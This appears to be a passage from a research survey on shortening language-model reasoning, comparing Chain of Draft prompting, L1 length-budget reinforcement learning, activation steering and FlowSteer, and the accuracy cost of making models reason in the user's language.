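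If the thresholds are roughly right, a fixed limit is a poor way to save tokens, because it gives easy questions more than they need and hard ones too few. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, GPT-4o used an average of 635 tokens per question when thinking step by step and 505 when told to be concise. Lee and colleagues estimate that 172 would be enough if each question got exactly as many as it needed.

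#### Chain of Draft

Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Draft*, limit each step of the reasoning instead of the whole response. Their prompt asks the model to think step by step with at most five words per step, and includes solved examples in that style. The number of steps is unlimited, so a longer problem can still get a longer solution. The table compares ordinary step-by-step reasoning with Chain of Draft:

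| Task | GPT-4o accuracy | GPT-4o tokens | Claude 3.5 Sonnet accuracy | Claude 3.5 Sonnet tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | 100% → 100% | 52 → 17 | 100% → 100% | 135 → 19 |
| Sports facts | 95.9% → 98.3% | 29 → 15 | 93.2% → 97.3% | 189 → 14 |
| Dates | 90.2% → 88.1% | 76 → 30 | 87.0% → 89.7% | 173 → 31 |
| GSM8K | 95.4% → 91.1% | 205 → 44 | 95.8% → 91.4% | 190 → 40 |
| GSM8K, no examples in the prompt | 94.8% → 84.4% | 278 → 76 | 90.4% → 65.5% | 249 → 74 |

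On GSM8K, both models wrote about 79% fewer tokens, but their error rates roughly doubled. Without the examples, Claude lost 25 points and scored only 3.6 points higher than when it answered without reasoning. Xu and colleagues suspect that models have seen little text in this terse style and need examples to do it well. Four models with 3 billion parameters or fewer lost 8 to 27 points on GSM8K.

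GSM8K, the hardest of these tasks, consists of grade-school problems, so the table can't show how Chain of Draft performs on problems with long solutions.

### Training a model to meet a token budget

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, used reinforcement learning to teach a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model to control its length. They added "Think for n tokens" to each training problem, with a different n each time, and used the reward

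$$r = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] - \lambda\,|n - t|$$

where t is the length of the response and λ is 0.0003. If the 300-token problem comes with a target of 150, a correct answer at 300 tokens earns 1 − 0.0003 × 150 = 0.955, while a wrong answer at exactly 150 earns 0. The reward therefore favors missing the target over missing the answer. But if a problem needs 4,000 tokens and the target is 512, a correct answer earns −0.05, and the model does better by giving a wrong answer at the right length.

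The model trained with this reward is L1-Exact. A second version, L1-Max, treats n as a maximum:

$$r = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] \times \mathrm{clip}\big(\lambda(n - t) + 0.5;\ 0, 1\big)$$

The reward is zero for a wrong answer of any length, 0.5 for a correct answer at the length limit, and higher for a shorter correct answer, so the model can use fewer tokens on easy problems.

Aggarwal and Welleck tested their model, L1, with reasoning-length targets from 512 to 3,600 tokens and found that accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of length, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of points. The slope was 0.24 for L1, compared with 0.37 for S1, an earlier method that cuts the reasoning off at the limit or adds "Wait" to prolong it. At 512 and 1,024 tokens, L1 scored 20 to 25 points higher than S1 because it plans a short solution instead of getting cut off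 halfway through a long one.

Training for length control lowered L1-Exact's average accuracy by only about 1 point, relative to a model trained with the same 4,000-token context but no length targets. The loss was much larger on AIME, a difficult high-school mathematics competition:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, 24,000-token context | 40.2% | 27.3% |
| Trained with a 4,000-token context, no length targets | 32.1% | 25.4% |
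| L1-Exact, longer budget | 24.8% | 22.5% |
| L1-Exact, 1,024 tokens | 10.2% | 12.3% |
| L1-Max, longer budget | 27.3% | 21.5% |
| L1-Max, 1,024 tokens | 16.3% | 11.9% |

L1-Exact scored 3 to 7 points below the model without length targets. Limiting it to 1,024 tokens removed about half or more of the remaining accuracy. On the easier MATH benchmark, L1-Max still solved 78.3% of problems using an average of 541 tokens.

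Words associated with checking and self-correction appeared about twice as often in 4,096-token responses as in 512-token ones. In one example with a 512-token target, L1-Exact added 104,976 and 186,624 and got 391,600, which is 100,000 too high. It did not correct the error, and its final answer was wrong. With a target of 3,600 tokens, it added the numbers correctly and solved the problem.

Average reasoning length was within about 3% of the target on mathematics, but off by about 40% on general knowledge questions from MMLU. Accuracy on MMLU also depended less on length, probably because extra reasoning doesn't help much if the model hasn't learned the relevant fact.

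### Steering toward concise reasoning

Azizi and colleagues built their steering vector from 50 problems with two solutions each. The reasoning model wrote a long solution in its usual style, and GPT-4o wrote a short one with as little English as possible. The vector is the mean activation at the last token of the short solutions minus that of the long ones. Adding it at every generated token shortens the reasoning.

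To choose the strength α, they limit how far steering can move the next-token probabilities. Let p be the original distribution and $p_\alpha$ the steered one. If a small push changes the token scores by a per unit of strength, and that rate itself changes by at most L per unit, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,p_\alpha) \le \tfrac14 a^2\alpha^2 + \tfrac14 La\,\alpha^3 + \tfrac1{16}L^2\alpha^4$$

The engineer picks a KL limit ε and solves for the largest α that respects it. When L is small, only the first term matters, and the answer is

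$$\alpha_{\max} = \frac{2\sqrt{\varepsilon}}{a}$$

Azizi and colleagues set ε to 0.001. If a is 0.2, for example, α can be at most about 0.32. Doubling the strength would require four times the KL allowance, consistent with the quadratic rule for mild steering.

The limit on steering strength is less strict than it sounds. The formula uses the median of a, the rate at which steering moves the scores, from 50 calibration examples, so in about half of those examples the scores move faster than the formula assumes. The limit also applies to one token at a time. Over a 4,000-token solution, a KL divergence of 0.001 per token can add up to 4. Some buildup is necessary to shorten the solution, because a model that writes nearly the same text will also write nearly as much of it. The KL limit also treats all tokens alike, although accuracy depends much more on some than on others. Still, when the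 strength was raised step by step in a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy on MATH-500 began to drop at a strength close to the calculated limit.

Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) also call the published version of the method *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression*. In this version, the KL limit affects the vector's direction as well as its strength, because they constrain the KL divergence while training the vector. They train it on 100 pairs of long and short solutions to favor the short ones. They report up to 69.4% fewer tokens on five benchmarks, including one for programming, with accuracy maintained.

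#### FlowSteer

A constant vector shifts every activation by the same amount. It can move the average of the long-winded activations to the average of the concise ones, but the two groups may also differ in shape. Li, Bergner and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Large Reasoning Models towards Concise Reasoning via Flow Matching*, train a small network u to move each activation along its own path:

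$$\frac{dx}{dt} = u(x, t), \qquad t \text{ from } 0 \text{ to } 1$$

If u were the constant αv, this would be ordinary steering. FlowSteer steers only at the paragraph breaks between reasoning steps. Its steered activations were on average 5.4 times closer to the concise ones, on several measures of distance, than those from SEAL, which adds a constant vector at the same breaks.

A learned path can also sharply reduce accuracy. A few entries in a model's activations are far larger than the rest, and training u in the standard way let them dominate. The steered 1.5-billion-parameter model then wrote random text up to the token limit and solved under 1% of MATH-500. Rescaling the activations and using a loss less sensitive to extreme values fixed this. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) points out that FlowSteer also handles only one attribute at a time and needs data for each task.

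### The methods at similar lengths

Azizi and colleagues tested Chain of Draft and their 2025 vector on the same models, so their results allow a fairly close comparison between prompting and steering. These are accuracies, with average tokens in parentheses:

| Model and benchmark | Plain reasoning | Chain of Draft | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GSM8K | 88.6% (1,080) | 87.9% (550) | 88.6% (536) |
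| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, GSM8K | 89.1% (2,610) | 89.1% (914) | 89.3% (850) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH-500 | 88.8% (3,984) | 88.2% (1,852) | 89.0% (1,543) |
| QwQ-32B, MATH-500 | 93.8% (4,508) | 93.8% (3,400) | 94.2% (2,222) |

On GSM8K, the prompt and the vector saved almost the same number of tokens and differed in accuracy by less than a point. On MATH-500, the vector saved more tokens without losing accuracy, but it solved only two to four more problems out of 500 than the prompt did. The vector's calibration problems came from the benchmarks themselves, which could have helped it. But a vector built from GSM8K worked nearly as well on MATH-500, with 88.8% accuracy and 1,631 tokens in the Qwen model, so the choice of calibration problems probably explains little of the result.

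Both benchmarks are fairly easy for these models. FlowSteer's tests include AIME 2024, which has 30 problems. These are results for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B:

| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reasoning | 87.9% (1,160) | 87.0% (3,341) | 50.0% (9,903) |
| Chain of Draft | 87.5% (925) | 89.0% (2,397) | 40.0% (10,595) |
| SEAL | 88.4% (846) | 90.2% (2,613) | 46.7% (9,934) |
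| FlowSteer | 88.6% (797) | 90.2% (2,549) | 53.3% (8,453) |

The scores in the AIME column come from a single run and range only from 12 to 16 correct answers. In QwQ-32B, Chain of Draft raised AIME accuracy from 63.3% to 70.0% and SEAL lowered it to 60.0%, reversing the order of the two methods. FlowSteer did best in both models, but the researchers reported the best of several strengths for FlowSteer and SEAL, while Chain of Draft had only one setting. Chain of Draft saved 28% of the tokens on MATH-500 in this study and 54% in the tests by Azizi and colleagues, with the same 7-billion-parameter model, so savings from different studies aren't interchangeable.

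FlowSteer's most striking result was raising R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's score on AIME 2024 from 6.7% to 33.3%, but the baseline was weak. Aggarwal and Welleck report 29.2% for the same unsteered model on the same exam. In the FlowSteer tests, the unsteered model's wrong answers averaged about 14,600 tokens, just under the 15,000-token limit, so most were probably unfinished. The researchers always had the model pick its most likely next token, which can trap it in a loop. Much of the improvement may therefore come from getting the model to stop before the limit.

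Fine-tuning is harder to compare with steering. The fine-tuned L1-Max scored 78.3% on MATH with 541 tokens, while FlowSteer scored 79.6% on MATH-500 with 2,915 tokens by steering a model of the same size. L1-Max came close to FlowSteer's accuracy with less than a fifth of the tokens, but much of that difference may come from L1's starting model, a version of R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B that had already had extra training in mathematics. A fair test would steer that starting model and compare it with L1 at the same lengths.

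Developers can also try to train a model to do the reasoning steps without writing them down. Heddaya, Roberts and colleagues (2026) found in *When Internalization Fails* that methods for doing this that work on simple tasks don't transfer to complex reasoning. This would be expected if hard problems require more steps than the model can do without writing them down.

### Reasoning in the user's language

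A user who wants to check a model's reasoning needs to be able to read it. Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Reason in Your Language*, tested six open reasoning models in 11 languages. Even when the prompt specified a language for the reasoning, the models often used English or Chinese instead. The researchers then began the reasoning for the model, with a sentence in the user's language that says it will think in that language. This almost always worked, but usually lowered accuracy:

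| Model | Benchmark | Reasoning in the requested language | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 32B | MGSM (grade-school mathematics) | 94.0% → 98.8% | 70.2% → 71.7% |
| | GPQA | 42.3% → 96.6% | 40.3% → 33.4% |
| | AIME | 46.3% → 97.9% | 25.5% → 17.0% |
| Skywork-OR1 32B | MGSM | 83.1% → 98.6% | 75.4% → 71.9% |
| | GPQA | 32.8% → 94.7% | 53.6% → 39.8% |
| | AIME | 32.9% → 95.8% | 44.8% → 29.6% |

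The added sentence lowered accuracy much less on easy problems than on hard ones, but it also changed the language of fewer responses to easy problems, because the models already used the requested language for most of them. In Skywork-OR1, it switched the language of about 16% of responses to the easy MGSM problems and 63% of responses to the hard AIME problems. If only those responses became less accurate, accuracy fell by roughly 23 or 24 points among the switched responses on each benchmark. This doesn't show that difficulty is irrelevant, because the switched MGSM responses may have been mostly in the model's weakest languages. But it suggests that the small average loss on MGSM understates the effect on users whose language the model didn't use without the added sentence.

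Reasoning in other languages may reduce accuracy partly because models are worse at using it, as well as at writing it. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) translated reasoning written in Swahili or Telugu into English and gave it back to the model, which usually answered more accurately than with the original text. The loss also depends on the language. When Lee and colleagues asked for responses in Chinese, Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro mathematics stayed at 74%, and GPT-4o's fell from 81% to 75%.

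Qi and colleagues fine-tuned R1-Distill 7B on 100 or 250 solved problems in Japanese, Thai or Telugu. The model then reasoned in the requested language more often, but its accuracy still fell. The training sets were small and the model dates from 2025 or earlier, so a newer model trained on much more multilingual reasoning may lose less accuracy.

Other changes of style can raise accuracy. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) uses SAE features to change a model's reasoning strategy. The method discards the more than 99% of features that don't promote words typical of a strategy, then ranks the rest by how well they control the model. Redirecting the model away from mistaken lines of reasoning raised accuracy by 7 points. Some of that gain could come from the extra chance to reconsider, which a plain instruction to try another approach would also provide.
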